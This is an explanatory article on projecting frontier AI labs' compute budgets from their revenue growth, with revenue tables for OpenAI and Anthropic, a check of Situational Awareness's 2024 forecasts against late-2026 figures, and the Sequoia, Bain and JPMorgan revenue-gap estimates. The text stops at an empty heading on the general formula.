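# Projecting AI compute budgets from the revenue growth of frontier labs

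## How revenue growth is turned into a compute forecast

AI forecasters often use a company's revenue growth to estimate how much computing power it will have in a few years. They apply this method to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and especially to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both labs rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they seldom publish how many they use. Forecasters work from revenue instead because the press reports it every month or two.

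AI labs improve their models largely by using more computing power, or compute. They use it to train new models, run experiments, and run finished models for customers (inference). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, regards growth in compute as the main physical trend behind progress at the frontier. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, and that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Any forecast of AI progress therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can keep paying for such growth.

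### Why revenue

Labs use revenue to pay for compute directly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and owed $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, for compute and infrastructure, according to its stock-market filing (reported by Dina in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026).

Revenue growth also makes others more willing to fund a lab's compute. In November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders have since committed to that plan. Lenders put up $34.5 billion for the chips through a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt,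 so the lenders are relying on Anthropic to have enough income to keep paying, with the chips as collateral.

Fast growth alone did not persuade the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to absorb losses on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic defaults. Lenders asked for 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because holders of the unguaranteed debt are repaid last. Anthropic also raised $65 billion from shareholders in late May 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

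Compute also produces revenue, which complicates the forecast. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, compared the two in January 2026 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion* reported the figures as $2 billion, $6 billion and over $20 billion of annualized revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025, against 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity. That is about $10 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt in each year. In Friar's view, more compute would have meant faster growth (The Decoder, *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*). Three years of figures are too few to show whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. If a chip shortage is limiting sales, a forecast based on revenue growth already assumes some of the compute it is meant to predict.

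### The chain in symbols

The calculation needs five inputs:

- *R₀*, the lab's revenue now, in dollars per year.
- *g*, the yearly growth factor. Revenue after *t* years is *R₀* × *g*^*t*.
- *m*, the spending-to-revenue multiple, here the compute spending that goes with each dollar of revenue.
- *L*, the lead time: the delay, in years, between ordering computing capacity and being able to use it.
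- *p*, the price of using one unit of computing power for a year. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips.

A lab that wants capacity at time *T* has to order it at time *T* − *L*. In the simplest version it orders as much as its revenue on that day supports, so its computing power at time *T* is

*C*(*T*) = *m* × *R₀* × *g*^(*T* − *L*) / *p*

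The formula uses exponential growth with the same growth factor every year, so it doesn't model slowing growth, in which the factor would shrink from one year to the next.

Suppose a lab has $50 billion of revenue, which doubles every year. It spends 60 cents of each dollar on compute, waits one year for capacity, and pays $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent. For capacity that arrives in three years, it places the order in two, when its revenue has reached $200 billion. That revenue supports $120 billion a year of compute spending, enough for 12 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI roughly estimates 16 million in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

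The forecast is more sensitive to *g* than to *m*. Raising *m* by half, to 0.9, raises the forecast by half, from 12 million to 18 million. Raising *g* by half, from 2 to 3, raises it to 27 million, because the change compounds over two years. The forecast also depends on the ordering rule. A lab confident enough to order against the revenue it expects on the delivery date, rather than the revenue it already has, ends up with 24 million instead of 12 million.

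These inputs are hard to estimate. Going by the ratio Tully took from the filing, Anthropic's compute spending was roughly 1.5 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2025. It fell to 0.48 times revenue by the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 0.58 in the third. A forecaster who used the 2025 value of *m* would have been wrong by a factor of about three within six months. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its annualized revenue late in the year was about the same, so its multiple was roughly 1. The multiple can stay above 1 for as long as investors are willing to cover the gap.

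The price of compute can be estimated from OpenAI's spending and chip stock in 2025. Epoch AI cites reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, and estimates that its stock grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Dividing the spending by the midpoint of those two stock figures gives around $15,000 per H100-equivalent per year, or $1.70 an hour. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would lower the annual price to about $10,000 within two years. But rental prices don't reliably follow this trend. Hourly prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, when supply was tight.

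Lead time varies with what the lab is buying. Installing chips in a finished building takes a few weeks to a few months. A new building takes much longer, and so can a large chip order. Anthropic announced a $63 billion chip lease with Broadcom in October 2026, and deliveries don't begin until 2027. A lab can shorten the wait by paying more. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, $5 billion, went to short-term contracts, which the company says cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. So *L* and *p* are not independent, and a forecast that combines a short lead time with a low price probably overestimates how much compute the lab will have.

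The formula also has no term for global chip production capacity, so it could project that a lab growing at *g* = 3 will order more chips than factories will produce.

### Four sums of money

News reports about AI spending mix up four quantities, and a forecast that divides the wrong one by revenue can be off by a factor of ten or more.

*Cluster cost* is the price of building one cluster, a set of AI chips that can work together on one training run, along with their buildings, power and networking. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that, as of May 2026, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run.

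*Compute spending* is what a lab pays in a given period to use computing power, whether it owns the chips or rents them. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual pace of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI's has been growing about threefold a year.

A *purchase commitment* is a contract to pay for capacity in future years. According to a filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, including leases that have not yet begun. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

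*Capital expenditure* is money spent up front on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. Most of it appears in the accounts of the cloud companies, not of the labs. Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026, by Tully's account, while its compute costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects combined capital expenditure for the largest cloud companies of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Axios pointed out in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that some of this money goes to data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, so the total is not a measure of usable compute.

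One data center can appear under all four headings. Suppose a cloud company builds the $38 billion data center and a lab rents it for five years. Spread evenly, the construction cost is $7.6 billion a year, and running costs bring the rent to $8.5 billion before any profit for the owner. A real rent would differ because buildings outlast chips. The cluster cost is then $38 billion, the lab's yearly compute spending is $8.5 billion, and its commitment on the day it signs is $42.5 billion. The cloud company books $38 billion of capital expenditure and the lab books none. If the lab has revenue of $50 billion, its "multiple" is 0.76, 0.17 or 0.85, depending on whether we divide the cluster cost, yearly spending or commitment by revenue. Anthropic's actual multiples from autumn 2026 are even further apart, at 0.58 for compute spending and about 11 for total commitments over annualized revenue.

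A forecaster can also work backwards from compute commitments to the revenue needed to support them. If Anthropic paid only the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, and compute stayed at 58% of revenue, it would need about $122 billion of revenue in those twelve months. But most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use, and much of it has no long-term contract behind it, as the company acknowledged in a passage quoted in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

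### Reported revenue, 2023 to 2026

The starting figure *R₀* is almost always a run rate, also called annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Anthropic annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. Recognized revenue is what a company books in a stated period under accounting rules, and for a growing company it is lower than the run rate. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on October 31, 2026, but it had recognized $17 billion in the quarter that ended a month earlier, which is $68 billion a year. OpenAI had a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of September and recognized $10 billion in the quarter that ended then, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

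Over a whole year the gap is wider. If a company's revenue triples at a steady pace, its run rate at the end of the year is about 1.65 times its revenue for the year. Anthropic grew faster than that. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, it ended 2025 at a run rate of $9 billion, and in December it projected about $4.5 billion in revenue for the year. Dividing a year's compute spending by the year-end run rate therefore understates spending as a multiple of revenue.

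The table below gives run rates in billions of dollars. Several come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). The earliest Anthropic figure is from the investment firm InterCapital, the one for May 2026 is from Fortune (2026), and the latest OpenAI figure is from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

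| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2023 | 1 | – | You and Bye |
| Turn of 2023–24 | 2 | 0.09 | Epoch AI; InterCapital |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 5 to 6 | 1 | Epoch AI; eWeek |
| About August 2025 | 13 | 5 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | over 20 | 9 | eWeek; You and Bye |
| February 2026 | over 25 | – | Epoch AI |
| End of March 2026 | – | 30 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | – | 47 | Fortune |
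| July–August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | You and Bye |
| End of September 2026 | about 50 | – | EconoTimes |
| October 31, 2026 | – | 81 | EconoTimes |
| End of November 2026 | about 50 | – | EconoTimes |

When a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives from the cloud company as revenue, whereas Anthropic counts the full price. Anthropic's column is therefore somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's.

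The entries also differ in quality, since some are statements by executives and others are press reports based on insiders or leaked documents. OpenAI's figure for the end of 2024 is a range because Epoch AI puts it at $5 billion and Friar at $6 billion. Anthropic warns that its run rate is not a forecast and comes from internal data that no outsider has verified.

The choice of months over which to measure growth matters more than differences of that size. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply revenue more than 120 times over a year. From the end of July to the end of October it rose from $65 billion to $81 billion, a pace that would multiply it about 2.4 times over a year. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled between August 2025 and August 2026, then was flat from the end of September to the end of November, and its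 quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections.

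## Situational Awareness: 100 billion dollars of revenue and the 100-billion-dollar cluster

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on the future of AI. In one essay, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he predicted that a company like Google or Microsoft could plausibly reach $100 billion a year of AI revenue by about 2026, and that global AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. He expected a single training cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and more than $1 trillion by 2030.

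Situational Awareness forecasts steep growth in both revenue and compute. Aschenbrenner projected the size of future clusters from the past growth of training compute, not from revenue. He only afterward considered whether AI would earn enough for investors to keep paying.

### From GPT-4 to the trillion-dollar cluster

"Situational Awareness" starts from the cluster on which OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of 3.2, a year, and the paper assumes that the largest cluster would keep growing at that rate.

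| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

Public estimates put the GPT-4 cluster at about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100. An H100 is two to three times as fast, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. Aschenbrenner estimated its cost in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each costs about $440 million for two years and $660 million for three. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each costs $250 million, and chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, so the total is about $500 million. People often quote $100 million for GPT-4, but that covers only a few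 months' rent for the final training run. Aschenbrenner pointed out that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that a lab also needs the chips for experiments and failed runs.

For the later rows, Aschenbrenner assumed that a dollar would buy about 35% more computing power each year. At 2022 prices, a cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion. Eight years of 35% improvements would divide that by 11, giving about $450 billion rather than his $1 trillion. Getting $1 trillion requires an improvement of about 22% a year. He did expect companies to pay more for power because they would have to build new plants, which could account for some of the difference. He called all of these numbers very rough.

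Nothing in the table is calculated from revenue, so every row would be the same if OpenAI's sales had been doubling every two years instead of every six months.

### Total investment

Aschenbrenner separately estimated that total AI investment worldwide would be $100 billion to $200 billion in 2024, and guessed that it would double annually. He looked at Nvidia's data center sales, which were about to reach $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year. Close to half of what companies spend on data centers goes on things other than chips. He also thought the AI boom would raise the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta by $50 billion to $100 billion in 2024.

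| Year | Annual AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power as a share of US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5 to 10 million | 1–2% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | about 100 million | 20% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% |

Doubling $150 billion twice gives $600 billion, so the figure in the 2026 row is slightly below what his rule gives. Total investment also grows more slowly than the largest cluster, because he expected a few leading labs to take a rising share of the world's chips. By his figures, the largest cluster would hold 1% to 2% of a year's chip shipments in 2024 and about 10% in 2028.

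As a check, he cited a forecast by the chipmaker AMD of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, which he took to imply over $700 billion of total spending. AMD sells those chips, so it had an interest in a high forecast. Investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of American GDP. As a precedent, he cited British railways, in which investors put a cumulative 40% of Britain's GDP between 1841 and 1850, the equivalent of $11 trillion over a decade in the United States today.

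### Two reports and a doubling time

Aschenbrenner argued that companies would make these investments if they expected the returns to justify them. As evidence of returns, he first cited two reports that put OpenAI's revenue run rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, a doubling in six months. He wrote that OpenAI would reach about $10 billion in late 2024 or early 2025 if that pace continued. Extending the same trend, he projected that a large technology company would reach $100 billion in mid-2026.

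With a six-month doubling time, growing from *A* to *B* takes 6 × log₂(*B*/*A*) months. Growing from $2 billion to $10 billion takes 2.3 doublings, or 14 months, and from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months. Starting from the $2 billion reported in February 2024, the trend reaches $10 billion in April 2025 and $100 billion in December 2026. Starting from $10 billion in early 2025 instead, it reaches $100 billion in the autumn of 2026. *Situational Awareness* rounds at each step, which makes its date around half a year earlier.

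The projection also switches companies. The $2 billion and $10 billion figures are OpenAI's revenue, but the $100 billion figure is for a company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta. Situational Awareness gives only one figure for those companies, an estimate that Microsoft was already earning about $5 billion of additional revenue from AI. If that revenue had doubled every six months from June 2024, it would have reached $100 billion in August 2026, close to the projected date. But Situational Awareness gives no growth rate for Microsoft, so the projection applies OpenAI's.

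Aschenbrenner described this as a very naive extrapolation, and two rounded figures aren't enough to estimate the uncertainty in their slope. He therefore checked the result against an existing market. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would take in $140 billion a year, so a quarter of subscribers would be enough to reach $100 billion. The add-on would be worth its price if it saved the average worker just a few hours a month.

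This test makes $100 billion of revenue look possible, but it doesn't show when revenue would reach that level. Aschenbrenner considered the speed of adoption a big uncertainty. Companies have to rearrange their work before a chatbot saves them much time, and he thought this might hold revenue back for some years. Once AI could join a company much like a new employee, adoption would become easier and revenue might jump.

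### Cluster cost per dollar of revenue

Aschenbrenner never stated a spending-to-revenue multiple, but his figures imply several. He wrote that the billions Microsoft and OpenAI were earning each year would have paid off the $500 million GPT-4 cluster. The cluster cost 0.25 times OpenAI's $2 billion annual revenue run rate, or 0.07 times the combined total when Microsoft's $5 billion is included.

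Situational Awareness gives only ranges for later clusters, such as "tens of billions". If cost grows by the same factor every year between its figures of $500 million in 2022 and $1 trillion in 2030, that factor is 2.6. The 2024 cluster would then cost about $3.3 billion, the 2026 cluster $22 billion and the 2028 cluster $150 billion. The 2024 cluster would cost 0.33 times the $10 billion in annual revenue projected for early 2025, and the 2026 cluster 0.22 times the $100 billion projected for mid-2026.

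These multiples compare a cluster's cost with revenue at around the time it is running or later, but a company has to order the cluster well before then. Aschenbrenner mentioned press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster for 2028. A company that ordered such a cluster in mid-2026, on reaching $100 billion of annual AI revenue, would be spending 1.0 times its annual revenue. If its revenue then kept doubling every six months, it would reach $1.6 trillion a year by mid-2028, and the cluster would cost only 0.06 times that. No company has had that much revenue; Amazon's total sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about $800 billion at an annual rate. Aschenbrenner didn't extrapolate revenue past $100 billion. To support the trillion-dollar cluster, he pointed instead to the tens of trillions of dollars that white-collar workers earn each year, some of which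 employers might pay for AI that could do the work.

*Situational Awareness* calls the boom "investment-led" because companies order chips, wait for the cluster, and train a model before selling it. As long as the last order pays off, investors fund a larger one, and the essay predicts that investment will outpace revenue. In its forecast, this is true in dollars but not in growth rates. Revenue quadruples each year while total investment doubles, but investment starts so much higher that the gap between world investment and one large company's AI revenue widens from about $145 billion in 2024 to $400 billion in 2026.

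The evidence that each tenfold increase in spending had paid off is weak. It consists of one completed case, GPT-4, and a prediction that the 2024 cluster would pay off if revenue stayed on course for $10 billion. Situational Awareness also compares the cost of a cluster with revenue, although the same revenue has to cover staff and the cost of serving customers.

### Power as the tighter limit

Aschenbrenner thought power, land, permits and construction were holding back the largest clusters, not willingness to spend. These took much longer than the year a buyer might wait for chips. Power contracts usually ran for many years, so there was little spare capacity to buy, and American electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. A 100-gigawatt cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, a fifth of what the country generates.

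Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could solve the power shortage. The Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania, already produced enough gas to generate almost 150 gigawatts. Supplying one 100-gigawatt cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the cluster's price. Efficient gas plants take about two years to build. He blamed the shortage on permitting rules and on climate commitments by governments and technology companies.

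If he was right, a forecaster has to estimate how much capacity investors will pay for and how much utilities can power, then use the smaller number. Faster revenue growth raises only the amount investors will pay for.

### Revenue by late 2026

OpenAI's revenue stayed fairly close to the six-month doubling trend for two years. The table compares that trend, starting in February 2024, with the run rates from the previous section, in billions of dollars.

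| Date | Doubling every six months | OpenAI's reported run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| August 2025 | 16 | 13 |
| End of 2025 | 25 | over 20 |
| February 2026 | 32 | over 25 |
| July–August 2026 | 57 to 64 | over 40 |
| End of September 2026 | 72 | about 50 |
| End of November 2026 | 90 | about 50 |

OpenAI's revenue was only about a fifth below the line by February 2026, but 45% below it by the end of November. Over the whole period, revenue doubled every 7.1 months on average. That doubling time was about one month longer than the line implied, which was enough to make revenue $50 billion instead of $90 billion.

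The $100 billion forecast was for a large technology company, though, and none is known to have come close. In January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put its AI business at a run rate of $13 billion, ahead of the $10 billion that Aschenbrenner's line gave for about that time. In April 2026 Microsoft reported that the run rate had passed $37 billion, up 123% in a year, which means it was doubling about every ten months. At that pace it would have reached about $45 billion by mid-2026, less than half the forecast, and would pass $100 billion around the middle of 2027.

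The Office test shows a similar shortfall. In July, Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud just hit a new milestone*, reported that Microsoft had more than 30 million paid seats for its AI assistant, 365 Copilot. That is about 9% of the 350 million subscribers Aschenbrenner counted, compared with the third he had imagined. Even at $100 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $36 billion a year. But seats may become a poorer measure of revenue, because Microsoft is starting to charge for usage on top of them. The number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the third quarter, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

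Total cloud revenue is the wrong measure for judging the forecast, because it includes ordinary storage, databases and computing as well as AI. Using it would make the forecast look like a success. Microsoft's cloud business Azure earned over $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show it growing by 48% in the next quarter. Amazon Web Services had a run rate of $184 billion in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion that quarter, or $123 billion a year.

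The growth of Google's cloud revenue gives a rough idea of how much of it comes from AI. That revenue doubled in a year, adding about $62 billion to the annual rate. Even if AI accounted for the whole increase, Google would need another $38 billion of AI revenue from elsewhere to reach $100 billion, and some may come from its search and advertising business. But part of the increase came from selling systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Those sales are revenue for Google but investment in computing capacity for the buyer, so they are weak evidence of how much the final users of AI are paying.

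The same money can also be counted twice when a lab rents from a cloud company. A customer pays Anthropic, and Anthropic passes much of the payment on to Amazon or Google. Nadella criticized growth that depends on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". A cloud company with such customers has AI revenue only as long as the labs can pay.

Aschenbrenner would have come much closer if the milestone had been for the labs. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of about $105 billion, although Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales inflates its share. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate alone was $81 billion. Customers were therefore spending roughly as much as he expected, but with two younger companies that, unlike Google or Microsoft, have no large older business to help pay for clusters.

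### Investment by late 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole of 2026, compared with the $500 billion in Aschenbrenner's table.

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, of which only $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. Growth in spending is a fairer comparison. The third-quarter total was 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, so they spent about $250 billion that year, and their spending has risen by about $480 billion in two years. Adding the $50 billion to $100 billion that Aschenbrenner attributed to the AI boom in 2024 gives $530 billion to $580 billion of AI investment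 in 2026. This estimate assumes that other spending stayed level. It also covers only four companies, while his forecast was for the whole world, so the true total is probably higher.

Accounting rules affect the comparison slightly. Microsoft now assumes that its data center buildings will last 25 years instead of 15, so some future leases no longer count as capital expenditure. Gerut found that this cut Microsoft's reported figure for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing what it spends. Comparing the new figure with older ones would therefore wrongly suggest that spending had slowed.

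Fitzgerald thinks these four companies will probably invest $1 trillion in 2027, which is close to Epoch AI's projection. Aschenbrenner had written that the world total could pass $1 trillion by then. His investment forecast was about right or, if anything, somewhat too low.

Chip shipments may not have kept up with spending. Doubling the 2024 figure in Situational Awareness gives 10 to 20 million H100-equivalents shipped in 2025, or 15 to 30 million over the two years. Epoch AI's rough count of 16 million at the end of 2025 is near the bottom of that range even though it includes older chips and spending was at or above the forecast.

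### The largest clusters

Aschenbrenner's cluster projections are harder to check because the labs publish so little. His figure for 2024 was accurate, as Elon Musk's company xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis that July. Aschenbrenner's trend implied about 300,000 by mid-2025, but the largest training clusters that companies had acknowledged by then had 100,000 to 150,000. At his rate of growth, those clusters were seven to eleven months behind.

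The 2026 row in Situational Awareness has 1 million H100-equivalents drawing one gigawatt and costing tens of billions of dollars. The ratios between those three numbers have held up well. The row assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, and OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data center is also within the row's cost range, although it is well above the $22 billion obtained by interpolating between the table's first and last rows.

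Those figures are requirements for a cluster of that size and don't establish that any lab had one running. OpenAI's 1.7 million chips were its whole stock, spread over several sites and shared between training, experiments and customers. A single million-chip cluster would have taken more than half of them. In total compute, a leading lab had passed the number in the 2026 row of Situational Awareness a year early. It is still uncertain whether any lab could use that many chips for one training run by late 2026.

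Construction has taken as long as Aschenbrenner warned. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Meta has agreed to lease data centers in Texas and Louisiana at an expected cost of $41 billion, but the leases don't begin until 2028 and 2029. These delays fit his view that building is harder than finding the money, but they don't show that power in particular was the cause.

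### Did investment run ahead of revenue?

Aschenbrenner's figures put world AI investment in 2024 at about 30 times Microsoft's AI revenue. His forecast for 2026 implied $500 billion of investment and $100 billion of AI revenue at one large company, a ratio of 5. The actual ratio was around 12, based on $530 billion to $580 billion of investment and about $45 billion of AI revenue at Microsoft. Revenue had grown faster than investment, as his growth rates implied, but by much less than he expected.

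AI investment could grow on schedule without the expected AI revenue because the largest buyers had other income. Aschenbrenner thought that once a large technology company earned $100 billion a year from AI, such companies would each be willing to invest at least many hundreds of billions. In 2026 Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google around $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta about $140 billion, though none of them is known to have reached that level of AI revenue. Meta said that Muse, its AI system, is "very compute-intensive to run" and will become profitable only after large gains in efficiency. Microsoft's net income was $133.7 billion in its last fiscal year, enough to pay for much of its construction. Predictions of these companies' spending based on their AI revenue would have been far too low.

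That other income no longer covers everything. Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, came to $62 billion for the four companies over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion over the same period, which Newsroom America attributes mainly to higher spending on property and equipment, much of it for AI. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, though a European fine and stocks of TPU systems contributed.

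Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that "we can fund this plan", and the company expects to spend more in 2027. But each increase now has to come from higher earnings, savings or borrowing. AI revenue therefore matters more to these companies' spending in 2027 than it did in the two years Aschenbrenner forecast correctly.

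## How much revenue a cluster has to earn: Sequoia, Bain and JPMorgan

Investors often run the calculation in the opposite direction from Aschenbrenner, starting with what companies are spending on data centers and working out how much revenue would justify it. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, arrived at $600 billion in 2024. In 2025 Bain, a consultancy, arrived at $2 trillion a year, and the bank JPMorgan at $650 billion a year. Differences in spending explain part of this spread, but much of it comes from different assumptions about how long the chips last and how much of the revenue goes to pay for them.

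### Sequoia: four times Nvidia's sales

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, first made his estimate in September 2023 and updated it the following June in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*. He doubled the annual rate of chip sales he expected Nvidia to reach, because chips make up about half the cost of a data center. He doubled it again so that the company renting the chips could keep a 50% gross margin. The $600 billion result implies Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year. His 2023 estimate started from $50 billion, according to StrictlyVC, and came to $200 billion.

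Cahn compared this with the revenue AI might bring in. He assumed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six other companies, including Oracle and Tesla. By his count, that left a shortfall of $125 billion in 2023 and $500 billion in 2024.

Cahn compared one year's revenue with the revenue that the chips have to earn over their whole lives. *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026) makes this explicit by defining his figure as the lifetime revenue needed for one year of capital expenditure. Subtracting yearly revenue from that figure works if companies spend the same amount every year, because each year's revenue then has to repay one year's spending, but spending was growing fast. Spread over five years, $600 billion is $120 billion a year, so the revenue missing in 2024 was much less than $500 billion.

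By July 2026 Cahn's figure had reached $1.5 trillion. He got the same answer by doubling the $750 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on data centers that year. His total for all the years since ChatGPT's launch was about $3 trillion, or $600 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $130 billion at the end of October. Other companies also sell AI, so the shortfall is smaller than the gap between those two numbers.

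Cahn thinks his rule will increasingly underestimate the revenue needed, because memory has become more expensive and Nvidia's sales leave out rival chips such as Google's TPUs. He has also become more optimistic about revenue, because AI coding tools gave companies a clearer way to earn money from data centers. Sequoia invests in startups, and Cahn argued that overbuilding would help them by making computing cheaper, while the losses would fall mainly on investors.

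### Bain: four times capital expenditure

The consulting firm Bain estimated in *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) that the world could need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and that building it would take about $500 billion a year. Based on cloud companies' accounts, Bain judged that a business can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of its revenue, so this spending would require $2 trillion in annual revenue.

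Bain then checked whether customers could pay that much. It assumed that companies would move all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud, and that they would also put their savings from AI into data centers. It estimated those savings at about 20% of spending on sales, marketing, customer support and research. The total still fell $800 billion short.

A year later, Bain tripled its estimate of the revenue needed. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reported that the firm now expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031. If that spending is again a quarter of revenue, revenue would have to be $6 trillion. Bain expects existing products to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, most of it from businesses, which leaves a gap of at least $4.2 trillion. It suggested that chatbots that carry advertising could bring in $200 billion or more, self-driving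 vehicles and other automation $400 billion, and robots and simulations used in industry $900 billion. Those add up to about $1.5 trillion, so at least $2.7 trillion more would have to come from products that don't exist yet.

### JPMorgan: a 10% return forever

In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts published an estimate that a 10% return on the AI investments they expected through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*). They compared this to an extra $34.72 a month from every iPhone user.

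The investment behind that figure was at least $5 trillion and possibly $7 trillion, according to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025). JPMorgan's analysts expected companies to raise $1.5 trillion of it by selling investment-grade bonds. The bank earns fees from arranging bonds and loans, so it profits if the construction goes ahead, but its analysts still warned that AI could repeat the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers would pay for.

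J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the bank's investment arm, repeated the $650 billion figure in January 2026 and called it feasible but "a high bar". Fortune (2026) reported that by June the bank had raised its spending estimate to $5.5 trillion. At the same ratio of revenue to investment, that spending would require roughly $700 billion in revenue a year.

### The general formula

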